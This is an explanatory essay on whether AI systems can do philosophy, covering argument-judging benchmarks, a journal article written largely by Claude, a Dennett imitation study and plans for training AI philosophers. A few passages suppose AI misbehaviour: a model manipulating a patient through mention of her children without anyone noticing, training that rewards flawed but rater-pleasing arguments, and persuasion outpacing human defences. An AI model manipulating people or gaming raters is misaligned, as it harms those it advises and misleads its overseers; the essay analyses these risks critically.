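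| Model | Error without extra thinking | Error with extra thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

Thinking lowered the error in six of the ten pairs, raised it in three and left one unchanged. On average, the error fell by about 0.001. Most of the changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Cooper and colleagues had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

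Every model was prompted to think step by step, so even the models without extra thinking wrote out some reasoning before giving a rating. The experiment therefore tested only whether further thinking adds anything.

It is also only weak evidence for the explanation about training. Each of the six pairs in the table compares one model with thinking turned on and off. The model keeps whatever it learned from training on mathematics in both cases, so these pairs can't show whether that training helped. The other four pairs come closer to testing the explanation because they compare separately trained versions of models from Alibaba and the French company Mistral. The versions trained to think had errors only about 0.003 lower on average. But the models in all four pairs are weak judges, with errors of at least 0.138, and stronger models may behave differently.

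The ranking of models gives some evidence on the other side. GPT-5, o3-pro and o3, all reasoning models, took three of the first four places. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had an error of 0.127, compared with 0.094 for o3. These models differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning training caused the improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training has no value for judging arguments. Both results would fit Huan and colleagues' finding that gains from mathematical training carry over to other subjects at a much lower rate.

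*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares rating arguments after written reasoning with rating them immediately. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error from 0.0651 to 0.0501, and Qwen's from 0.1082 to 0.0997. The researchers call this a small evaluation and give no uncertainty intervals. Some reasoning therefore seems to help, at least in a strong recent model, and the first few paragraphs may provide most of the benefit. More effort can do harm when nothing checks the result. In *The Counterexample Game*, repeated rounds of objection and repair left models with longer, less natural and circular definitions.

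### Newer models

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. It now makes up 60% of the score in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Redwood Research. Guessing scores 0, and the researchers estimate that noise in the human ratings limits the best achievable score to about 91. Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6 (± 2.1). Two of the index's six authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 5.

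The figures from 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable. Epoch AI explains that the newer score for judging critiques is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, with an estimated ceiling of 85. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested other models on 747 critiques from the dataset. The original prompt for all seven scales was not public, so the paper used its own and warned against comparing its scores with the published ones.

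Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the ceiling for judging critiques around August 2027. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capabilities has also risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The two trends fit the carry-over claim, but scores can rise together for other reasons, and points on one index don't convert into points on the other. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash outscore their companies' other models on many benchmarks but not on this one, so general ability doesn't fully determine how well a model judges arguments.

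Another 20% of the index measures consistency. Researchers might ask a model how probable it is that people have free will, then ask a fresh copy how probable it is that people have free will *and* that determinism is true. The second probability must not be higher than the first. A model that often fails such tests is an unreliable guide, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Newcomb's problem

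The last 20% of the index comes from questions about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box.

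*Evidential decision theory* recommends the choice that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. *Causal decision theory* considers only the effects of the choice. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, and the theory recommends taking both. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

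In 2024, Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about problems like this. Cooper and colleagues list it among datasets with questions about what a theory recommends or which view a model favours. A newer benchmark, DTBench, separates these two kinds of question. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, each checked by a second expert, and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly, compared with 40% expected from guessing.

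Models also do well at recognising philosophical views in legal writing. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that leading models labelling the views expressed in 220 US Supreme Court opinions agreed with law-trained annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

A model can do both tasks without deciding which theory of choice or of law is correct. DTBench records how often a model's attitudes match evidential decision theory, but its score leaves out the 130 attitude questions because they have no agreed answers.

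## A journal article written mostly by a language model

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, directed the work and is the only listed author. The editor in chief explained that the publisher, Wiley, does not accept AI systems as authors (Svensson, 2026, *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*). Goldstein instead mentions Claude in the acknowledgements, and he supplied a report on how he had used it.

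### Who did what

In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. The table lists the parts of the work and the main skill each requires.

| Part of the work | Who did it | Skill required |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Goldstein | Choosing a question and seeing that an answer is worth defending |
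| Scope | Goldstein narrowed the topic | Judging how much one article can establish |
| Arguments | Goldstein developed some, Claude the rest | Finding premises that support the thesis and foreseeing objections |
| Prose | Mostly Claude, with some editing by Goldstein | Explaining the argument clearly and in a sensible order |
| Corrections | Goldstein corrected some errors | Noticing mistakes |
| Approval of drafts | Goldstein | Knowing when the work is good enough |

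Supplying a thesis can be a large part of the philosophy. Suppose someone asks a model to defend the claim that a promise to a robber creates an obligation but gives the robber no right to demand the money. Whoever chose that claim has already noticed that an obligation might exist without a corresponding right, and has guessed that this could explain why people's verdicts on coerced promises conflict. The model still has plenty to do, but it starts from an idea that many people working on the problem would not have had.

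Claude's share shows that it can build much of a sustained argument to a standard that a specialist and a journal accepted. It is harder to know who deserves credit for foreseeing objections, because the finished text looks the same whether the writer thought of an objection or a supervisor raised it in a comment on a draft. The corrections show that Claude made mistakes it did not catch, and a supervisor who knew the subject less well would presumably have missed some of them too.

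To separate Goldstein's contribution from Claude's, researchers could commission four articles on the same thesis: one by Goldstein alone, one by Claude alone, one by Claude under Goldstein's direction, and one by Claude under a first-year student's direction. Experts could then compare them without knowing who wrote or directed each. The published article corresponds only to the third.

### One success from many possible attempts

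A published article is also weak evidence about what a model usually produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor model writes a publishable draft 2% of the time and a good model does so 50% of the time. A philosopher asks one of them for 50 independent drafts and submits the best. The chance that at least one of the poor model's drafts is publishable is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Success is practically certain with the good model, which makes it only about 1.6 times as likely as with the poor one, so a success hardly helps anyone tell the two models apart. If the philosopher had submitted the first draft unread, a success would have been 25 times as likely with the good model as with the poor one.

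Goldstein guided Claude through successive drafts instead of picking one from a pile, but rejecting unsatisfactory drafts is also a form of selection. Publicity is selective too, because an AI-written article is more likely to make the news if a good journal publishes it than if it is rejected. The journal's editor in chief also described the publication as an experiment, and the editors may have accepted the article partly for that reason.

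Typical AI-written papers seem to be worse. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) says journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, although he expects AI systems to drive much of philosophical research eventually. These papers are not a fair sample either, since editors probably recognise AI writing most easily when it is bad.

Published papers are biased in the opposite direction, because referees have already removed many of the weak ones. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He notes that the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms are accepted. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human papers would flag about 5% of all papers even if none involved AI.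 "Some assistance" is also a broad category, and the estimate does not measure how good the papers are.

### A competition for AI essays

Two philosophers at the National University of Singapore have organised a more open test, the *AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley 2026). Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. An AI system had to generate most of each essay, though humans could give some guidance, and entrants had to explain how they had produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The best essays will receive prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. Forethought Research is paying for the competition, which closed on 31 October 2026. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

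According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, the organisers want to gauge AI's philosophical abilities in a way that is transparent to philosophers. The reports on method should help judges see whether a good idea came from the entrant or the model. But entrants will submit their best essays, so the winners will show what AI can produce with skilled help and selection, not what it usually produces. The announcement mentions no human essays for comparison, so the judges will have to rely on their own sense of what makes a good human essay. They may also agree less about whole essays than Cooper and colleagues' raters did about short critiques, since an essay can be original but careless, or sound but dull.

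### Imitating Daniel Dennett

A few years earlier, in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tested whether a model could pass for a philosopher. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, extra training on the works of Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without choosing the best. Participants saw the five answers together and tried to pick out Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

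Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work averaged 51%, which was well above chance but far lower than the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary research participants did little better than chance. Suppose that an expert recognised Dennett's answer on a share *k* of the questions and guessed among all five answers on the rest. Then:

k + (1 − k) / 5 = 0.51

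This gives a *k* of about 0.39, so on this simple assumption the experts recognised Dennett on only about four questions in ten.

The experiment tested whether the model's answers resembled Dennett's, not whether they were good philosophy. Dennett had published views on many subjects, so a model could sound like him by recombining what he had already written. If Dennett was wrong about free will, a good imitation of his answer could also be wrong.

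People still find it hard to tell language models' writing from humans'. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. They consistently did better than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time. Someone who recognised the source of half the justifications and guessed the rest would score about 75%. We can't tell from the two studies whether imitation has improved, because they used different tasks and numbers of answer options.

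The clearer change is that people ask models to do more. GPT-3 produced short answers in a known style, while Claude drafted an entire article. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. It divides a philosophical question into tasks such as investigating sources, developing arguments and examining objections, and then constructs an overall answer. It stores each argument's premises separately from the claim about how they support the conclusion, so that either can be challenged in later inquiries. It also uses Lean to check formalised arguments. So far it covers only philosophical questions about AI research, and Clay describes its design and aims but does not report tested results.

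### Outlook and voice

Some philosophers think none of this is philosophy, however good it becomes. Kaufman, who expects philosophers to go on disagreeing about every major question, thinks people who use AI to find philosophical truths have misunderstood their subject. He holds that a philosophical work expresses its author's history, outlook and voice as much as it describes its topic, so it matters where a philosopher's ideas come from and how she puts them. He also argues that beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which a language model lacks. Finally, he considers talking with colleagues essential to philosophy, and objects to philosophers who would rather work alone with a chatbot.

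Persistent disagreement does not by itself support the claim about voice. Historians have disagreed for a century about what caused the First World War, but a document that bears on the question is useful whichever historian finds it. Kaufman's view also fits some kinds of philosophy better than others. A summary of Nietzsche loses much of what people read him for, but Gettier's counterexamples would have worked just as well if published anonymously. One reader replied to Kaufman that his description did not fit formal philosophy, since logic and parts of metaphysics are about proving things.

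Other philosophers compare philosophy to an activity that people do for its own sake. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom recounts a Facebook discussion in which some philosophers called philosophy a conversation and others called it a game. One said he would no more use AI in his papers than look up the answer to the day's Wordle puzzle. These comparisons explain why a philosopher might refuse AI's help, but they concern the writer's experience. Someone who reads a paper on coerced promises to understand such promises has no obvious reason to care whether its author enjoyed working out the argument.

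### What readers gain

To test whether AI has made a paper better, Bloom proposes that experts compare versions written with and without it, not knowing which is which. If the version written with AI is better, and no harm such as environmental damage outweighs the gain, he thinks an author who could have used AI and didn't has been irresponsible. He compares such an author to a cancer researcher who chooses to do shoddy work.

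The comparison with cancer research is open to Kaufman's reply that a cure can be shown to work, whereas a theory of free will cannot. A more modest standard, which avoids this difficulty, is to judge a paper by the understanding it gives its readers. A reader may see that an argument uses "voluntary" in two senses, or that a theory she liked has an unattractive consequence, without learning which theory is true. If she can follow and check the point herself, she understands it equally well whether a person or a model made it first.

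A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, replying to Kaufman, describes much of this work as "combinatorial mapping". A philosopher tries one objection after another against a claim, or varies a theory and sees which objections the new version escapes. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become superhuman at this because the main difficulty is the number of combinations. That seems too quick, since someone still has to judge which objections succeed, and Cooper and colleagues found that models sometimes misjudge them. But a map of the possible moves could help readers even if it contained no entirely new idea. Svensson similarly asks which human philosophers can honestly claim to have had one.

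By this standard, bad prose counts against an article because it makes the argument harder to understand. Many philosophers complained that the article Goldstein published was wordy, complicated and clumsy, though Svensson notes that this problem is not new in philosophy.

Authorship can also help readers decide what is worth reading. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) finds Eric Schwitzgebel's points about AI-written papers that the person behind them has merely "nodded-through" valuable, but doubts the claim that human experts think differently and better than language models. Even if they don't, their time is limited, and a philosopher who can finish two papers a year will usually choose the two ideas she thinks most promising. Someone who can generate a hundred has less need to choose, so readers can infer less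 from the existence of any one paper. This gives a busy reader a good reason to prefer human authors. The reason weakens once she has read the paper and checked its argument, although she may still have to trust the author to have described opponents fairly and not to have left out a serious objection.

*Philosophy & Public Affairs* decided after the experiment to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes associate editor Seth Lazar's reasons for the policy. He says that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to do the first but few to do the second. Readers may still have learned something from the article, but a hiring committee that sees it on Goldstein's list of publications can't easily tell how much of the skill in it is his.

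### Two ideas of philosophical skill

A future model might choose its own thesis, write an article without help, and win a blind comparison against the best human philosophers. Bloom would then have to count the article as better scholarship and, by his standard, credit the model with philosophical skill. Kaufman could accept the judges' ratings but still deny that the model had done philosophy, because no person's outlook lay behind the text. Better arguments from later models would not answer his objection.

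The two views also differ on how much credit Claude and Goldstein deserve for the 2026 article. If skill is the ability to produce arguments that improve readers' understanding, Claude showed a good deal of skill, and Goldstein's choice of thesis was valuable because it gave Claude something worthwhile to argue for. A model that chose equally good theses would have that part of the skill too. If skill includes developing an outlook through one's own life and conversation, the thesis may be the only part of the article that expresses such an outlook, and Claude's fluent prose may even have obscured it.

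Jimenez-Cordero suggests that if philosophy is an expression of the human condition, AI may be unable to do it for us but could still start doing philosophy for itself. A philosopher who thinks voice is essential could accept that, provided the system had its own point of view to express. An essay competition would be a poor test of whether it has one, because a model trained on human writing can adopt almost any point of view on request.

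## Whether better general AI brings better philosophy

Someone who expects AI systems to automate scientific research may expect them to automate philosophy at about the same time. Her reasoning could go like this:

1. Philosophy uses the same general capacities as science.
2. Training that enables AI systems to automate science will strengthen those capacities.
3. AI systems will apply the strengthened capacities to philosophy.
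4. When they do, philosophy will improve about as fast as science.

Kaufman would reject line 1, because he thinks philosophy also requires a human outlook. BonJour could accept it, because he thinks scientists rely on rational insight too. Huan and colleagues found that most models trained on mathematics improved much less in other subjects, which gives a sceptic some reason to doubt line 2. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, worries mainly about line 3. McGinn denies line 4 for the problem of consciousness, and Wei Dai doubts it for philosophy in general.

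### From Williamson to automation

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues from Williamson's anti-exceptionalism that if developers can build AI systems that automate the natural and formal sciences, they can also build systems that automate philosophy. Otherwise, philosophy would be exceptional. The argument relies mainly on two of Williamson's claims. He thinks that philosophical methods overlap a great deal with scientific ones, so a system that can use the methods of science should be able to do philosophy. He also thinks that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, which suggests that thousands of copies of a model could work on separate parts of a problem at once. The author nevertheless thinks, without much confidence, that Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

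Anti-exceptionalism doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the sciences themselves differ greatly in how much AI can speed them up. A proof checker can verify a model's proof almost immediately, while a medical researcher may wait ten years to learn whether a treatment prevents deaths. AI systems will presumably automate some sciences before others, so philosophy could come last by a few years and still be an ordinary science.

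Dividing the work among many copies also requires results that are reliable enough to build on. If a conclusion depends on ten results, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can catch most of the errors before anyone combines the results. Philosophers can check whether the ten results are consistent, but they often have no way to check each one individually.

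### Philosophy as a by-product of reason

Answering Newcomb's problem correctly did not help our ancestors have more children. Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution selected for a broader faculty of reason, and that the ability to discover philosophical truths came with it. Williamson used a similar point to argue against a special philosophical faculty, while Bentham's Bulldog uses it to predict that training AI for general intelligence might bring philosophical ability in the same way, and that developers will select for that ability more directly than evolution did because they want systems that think clearly about important subjects. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* also concludes that AI systems at or above the human level would be philosophical.

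The human example supports line 4 less well than it supports the earlier lines. People in 1600 had much the same brains as people today. Since then scientists have found out what stars are made of and how cells copy their genes, while philosophers still argue about free will. Part of this contrast exists because questions tend to stop being counted as philosophy once they are solved, but people with the same evolved abilities have still made progress on different questions at very different speeds.

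A critic could also say that people have philosophical knowledge only because some philosophical facts are about people. If moral facts are about what we would value under ideal conditions, it isn't surprising that we have some insight into them, but an AI system might have none. Bentham's Bulldog replies that whether God exists doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. He adds that if moral truth does depend on our attitudes, AI systems should find it easier to discover, because we can verify what people would care about in a given situation. That seems too optimistic, because researchers can observe what people value after a week of discussion but not what they would value under ideal conditions, which nobody has ever been in.

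In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues more briefly that a system better than humans at everything is better than humans at philosophy, so sufficiently advanced systems will have the ability eventually. This is true almost by definition, so it doesn't establish how long philosophy might lag behind mathematics. Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter, because people may want philosophical help from systems that are not yet superhuman, and providing it could take specialised data and effort.

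### Set theory and Solomonoff induction

Wei Dai is suspicious of the idea that the same AI techniques would work equally well for science and philosophy. In a 2023 remark quoted in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he says that we understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that the two sets of methods look different, at least superficially. A comment under the post adds that mathematics has logic and set theory as a formal model, and science has Solomonoff induction. Both models are far from perfect, according to the comment, but "there's nothing even remotely like them for philosophy".

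From a short list of axioms about sets, mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics, which gives them an exact standard for what counts as a proof. Ray Solomonoff proposed a similarly exact standard for prediction in the early 1960s. Imagine writing down everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s, *x*, and considering every program that a general-purpose Turing machine could run. A program that is ℓ digits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so short programs count for most. The predictor discards every program whose output conflicts with the observations and adds up the weights of the rest:

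M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs whose output begins with x

The probability that the next digit is 0 is then M(*x*0) / M(*x*), where *x*0 is *x* with a 0 added to the end. Suppose, for simplicity, that *x* is 010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 digits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 digits long and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%.

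The procedure favours simple theories that fit the data, as good scientists do. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai recalls that when he was about 20, he saw this way of assigning starting probabilities as part of an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. However, nobody can carry out the procedure exactly, because it requires knowing which programs will eventually produce the right output, and Turing's work implies that no method can always determine this.

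One reply is that scientists did very well without a formal model of science. Newton published his law of gravity nearly three centuries before Solomonoff's work, and Euclid proved theorems more than two thousand years before anyone wrote down axioms for sets. Today's AI systems don't calculate Solomonoff's probabilities either. The reply is weaker for mathematics, though, because Lean depends on formal logic, and automatic checking has helped developers train models on proofs. The commenter also treats formal models mainly as a sign of understanding. On this view, people who understand a subject well can formalise it, make faster progress in it and build AI systems that are good at it. If so, the lack of a formal model of philosophy is a bad sign even though it doesn't cause the slow progress.

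Williamson could answer that Solomonoff induction already covers much of philosophy, since he thinks philosophers should also choose simple theories that fit the evidence. But the procedure takes the evidence as given. Given every verdict philosophers have reached about coerced promises, it would predict their next verdict extremely well without showing whether any of the verdicts was right. Philosophers often disagree about which verdicts to treat as evidence. Another commenter mentions Edward Zalta, who has worked on formalising ontology, the study of what exists. Work like his can make a theory's consequences exact, but philosophers still have to decide whether to accept the theory.

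### Slow progress and six-fingered hands

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai suggests that philosophy may be a completely general way of solving problems, which people use when they have no established method. He is therefore not an exceptionalist in BonJour's sense. He does think philosophy is unusual, because it is very slow and nobody can tell when it has finished. Mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof, but there may be no fixed number of objections and replies that is enough to settle a philosophical one. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that can keep revising its answer and may eventually stop at the right one, but gives no signal that it has stopped.

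The same post divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and revising how one does both based on what came before. Wei Dai thinks machine learning might capture evaluation, which is roughly what Cooper and colleagues' dataset tests. Developers might then be tempted to search for whatever arguments the evaluator rates highest. But models have few good examples from which to learn to propose new ideas, and changes in how philosophers propose and evaluate ideas are mostly hidden. A system that only evaluates well could therefore go wrong in the long run, just as a philosopher who never revised her standards would.

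*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) illustrates the problem of feedback by comparing philosophy to drawing hands. At the time, programs that generated impressive landscapes often drew hands with four or six fingers. Hands were a small part of most training images, and other objects often hid some of the fingers. But Wei Dai expected developers to solve the problem, because anyone can spot a bad hand, people understand anatomy, and photographers can always take more pictures. Good philosophy is also scarce in training data, but it has none of these advantages. In a later comment, he said that image generators had become much better at hands, but leading models in 2025 still couldn't count the fingers in a picture. When shown eight fingers, three models answered ten and one answered twelve.

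A reader of the post asked why AI systems wouldn't become competent at philosophy by default, from existing philosophical writing and human ratings. The reader thought people would easily notice incompetence and wouldn't hand power to systems they knew were incompetent, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The reader added that judging philosophy might be hard, but so is judging economic policy. Wei Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. He also feared that AI systems would become skilled at persuasion before people learned to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments.

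A philosopher will notice obvious incompetence, such as when a model equates reporting a belief with sharing it. Mistakes are harder to catch when a model produces good arguments from a mistaken starting point, and harder still when it also produces good arguments for that starting point.

A different reply, from a commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, is that philosophers can get more feedback than they do. The commenter expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking in isolation, arguing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. When Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions this would help with, the commenter gave the example of why people do things, which is at least partly an empirical question. Running a company could well improve someone's practical judgement, but it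 is hard to see how it would show whether the continuum hypothesis is true or whether a promise to a robber is binding.

Commercial incentives are also relevant to line 3. A company that sells a better programming assistant earns more money immediately, while few customers would pay extra for a more accurate view of free will. In 2024 Wei Dai complained that more people were visibly working on AI-generated hands than on AI philosophy. A few months earlier he had described someone who was confident that their unpublished idea would make AI systems philosophically competent, but who was too busy to discuss it. More people now work on the problem, including those behind the Conceptual Reasoning Index and the AI Philosophy Competition, but the competition's prizes are small. Companies might invest more if philosophical mistakes began to cost them money, though they would first have to recognise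 the mistakes.

### Being able and being disposed

Carlsmith thinks much of philosophy consists of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, for example, but people are less sure about emotional rhetoric. AI systems will face many such cases. Carlsmith distinguishes between a system's *capability* to extend our concepts in ways we would endorse on reflection and its *disposition* to reason in those ways when it decides what to do. He calls this kind of philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because some questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer.

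Suppose a highly capable system is advising a woman about an operation. It can predict that she will agree if it mentions her children and refuse if it gives her only the statistics. It may also know exactly what thoughtful people would say about using her children to persuade her. That knowledge would help it avoid manipulating her, but it would be equally useful for manipulating her without anyone noticing. Asking her permission may not solve the problem because, as Carlsmith points out, a system might be able to predict how her answer will depend on the way it puts the question.

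Improving the capability therefore need not improve the disposition, and in some kinds of training it could make things worse. When people rate a model's arguments, training rewards whatever they approve of. A model that becomes much better at predicting the ratings may learn that a flawed argument in a style the raters like gets as much reward as a sound one. Its understanding of what they would endorse on reflection could also improve without affecting what it writes.

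Carlsmith regards disposition as the main challenge, but he sees it as part of the wider problem of getting good work from capable systems when the work is hard to check. He thinks philosophy may be an especially hard version of this problem because ethics, unlike forecasting, never provides empirical feedback. He also warns against exaggerating the danger, because people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on with their lives, and nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI system should not kill people or lie about its motives.

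Whether human-like philosophy is the right aim depends partly on whether moral questions have objective answers. If they do, a system that reasons in ways people would endorse might repeat their mistakes. On a Forethought podcast, Matthew Adelstein (known as Bentham's Bulldog) leans towards telling AI systems to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects both instructions to produce the same result eventually.

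### Choosing reasoning habits by their results

Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans for improving AI philosophy without an answer key. He credits the one he finds most promising to Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general habits of reasoning. One system might rely on intuitions about particular cases, while another might favor simple theories. The developers would see which constitutions did best on questions that people can check, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the systems that did best philosophical questions and trust the answers.

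Shulman's plan resembles Weinberg and colleagues' suggestion for testing intuitions, and it would probably remove careless reasoning and overconfidence. But the tests can only select for habits that affect scores. Suppose there are 16 systems, one for each combination of four habits that a system can have or lack, and only two of the habits affect answers to checkable questions. Four systems will then tie for first place. They will share the best settings of those two habits and differ in the other two, which might include how much weight they give to verdicts on moral cases. Developers who consult all four will see them disagree about pushing the hiker. If the developers keep only one of the four, its approach to moral cases will be a matter of chance, and they won't be able to tell this from its test record.

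A habit that helps with checkable questions could mislead on questions that can't be checked. In physics, distrusting an intuition that conflicts with a simple and successful theory is often right. If morality is more complicated than physics, the same habit will lead to moral theories that are too simple. The best systems will all share the habit, so they will agree with one another, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning well in science may differ from reasoning well in ethics, and that anyone who starts with the wrong intuitions may be unable to reach some moral truths. He hopes that superintelligent systems would at least avoid common human biases, such as ignoring the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture.

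Developers could partly test the plan first. They could select constitutions using mathematics and physics alone, then see whether the winning constitutions also did best at forecasting. If the advantage didn't carry over even between fields where answers can be checked, developers would have little reason to trust it in ethics. They could also train systems only on writing from before 1930, ask them what it is to calculate by rule, and compare their answers with Turing's. A close match would be encouraging, but experts were able to agree on an answer to Turing's question, so it may not be typical of the questions philosophers still debate.

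### A ladder of graders

The other plan relies on the idea that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. A philosopher may see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent without being able to write anything as good. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train systems slightly better than the graders, and those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could also build several such chains of systems and trust the conclusions on which they converged.

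Small changes in the graders' standards could build up without anyone noticing. Suppose graders compare pairs of arguments, and that each new generation reverses its predecessor's verdict on a random 2% of pairs. That would look like excellent agreement at every step. After *n* generations, the share of pairs on which the newest graders agree with the original philosophers is:

[1 + (1 − 2 × 0.02)ⁿ] / 2

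After 20 generations this is about 72%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The philosophers could discover the disagreement by grading some pairs themselves, but they couldn't easily tell whether it meant the ladder had gone wrong. Better graders *should* sometimes overrule worse ones, so a working ladder could produce the same figure.

Real errors are unlikely to be random, which could make them harder to detect. If Claude Opus 4 had been one of the graders, it would have rewarded the next model for repeating its own mistake about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and that model might then have passed the mistake on. Several ladders could share the same error if their first models learned from the same writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In a discussion under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, someone suggested building better and better models of philosophy and looking for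 agreement among them. Someone else replied that the models might fail on entire classes of problems that nobody had yet thought to test.

Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian would be equally good philosophers, in which case different ladders might never converge. That failure to converge would at least be visible. He also admits that the ability to recognise good philosophy might eventually stop exceeding the ability to produce it, but he would find it a bit surprising if this happened suddenly. A gradual loss of accuracy would be enough to cause trouble, though, and would attract less attention. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him on the Forethought podcast, doubted that systems could evaluate themselves recursively as well as the plan requires. They also discussed how rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock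 in something mediocre.

### What the 60% estimate covers

Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, though he says he doesn't know when it would happen. The estimate doesn't cover philosophy as a whole, and it isn't the probability that anyone will build such systems or that Shulman's plan or the ladder would work.

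He also claims, without giving a number, that AI systems will probably come closer to the right moral answers than humans do, even if they don't reach them. He places current models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below doctoral students, and he would be surprised if future systems could not somewhat exceed the best human philosophers. He thinks general superintelligence might or might not bring exceptional philosophical ability by default. These judgements don't cover how fast AI will improve at philosophy compared with science, so someone could accept all of them and still expect philosophy to lag decades behind.
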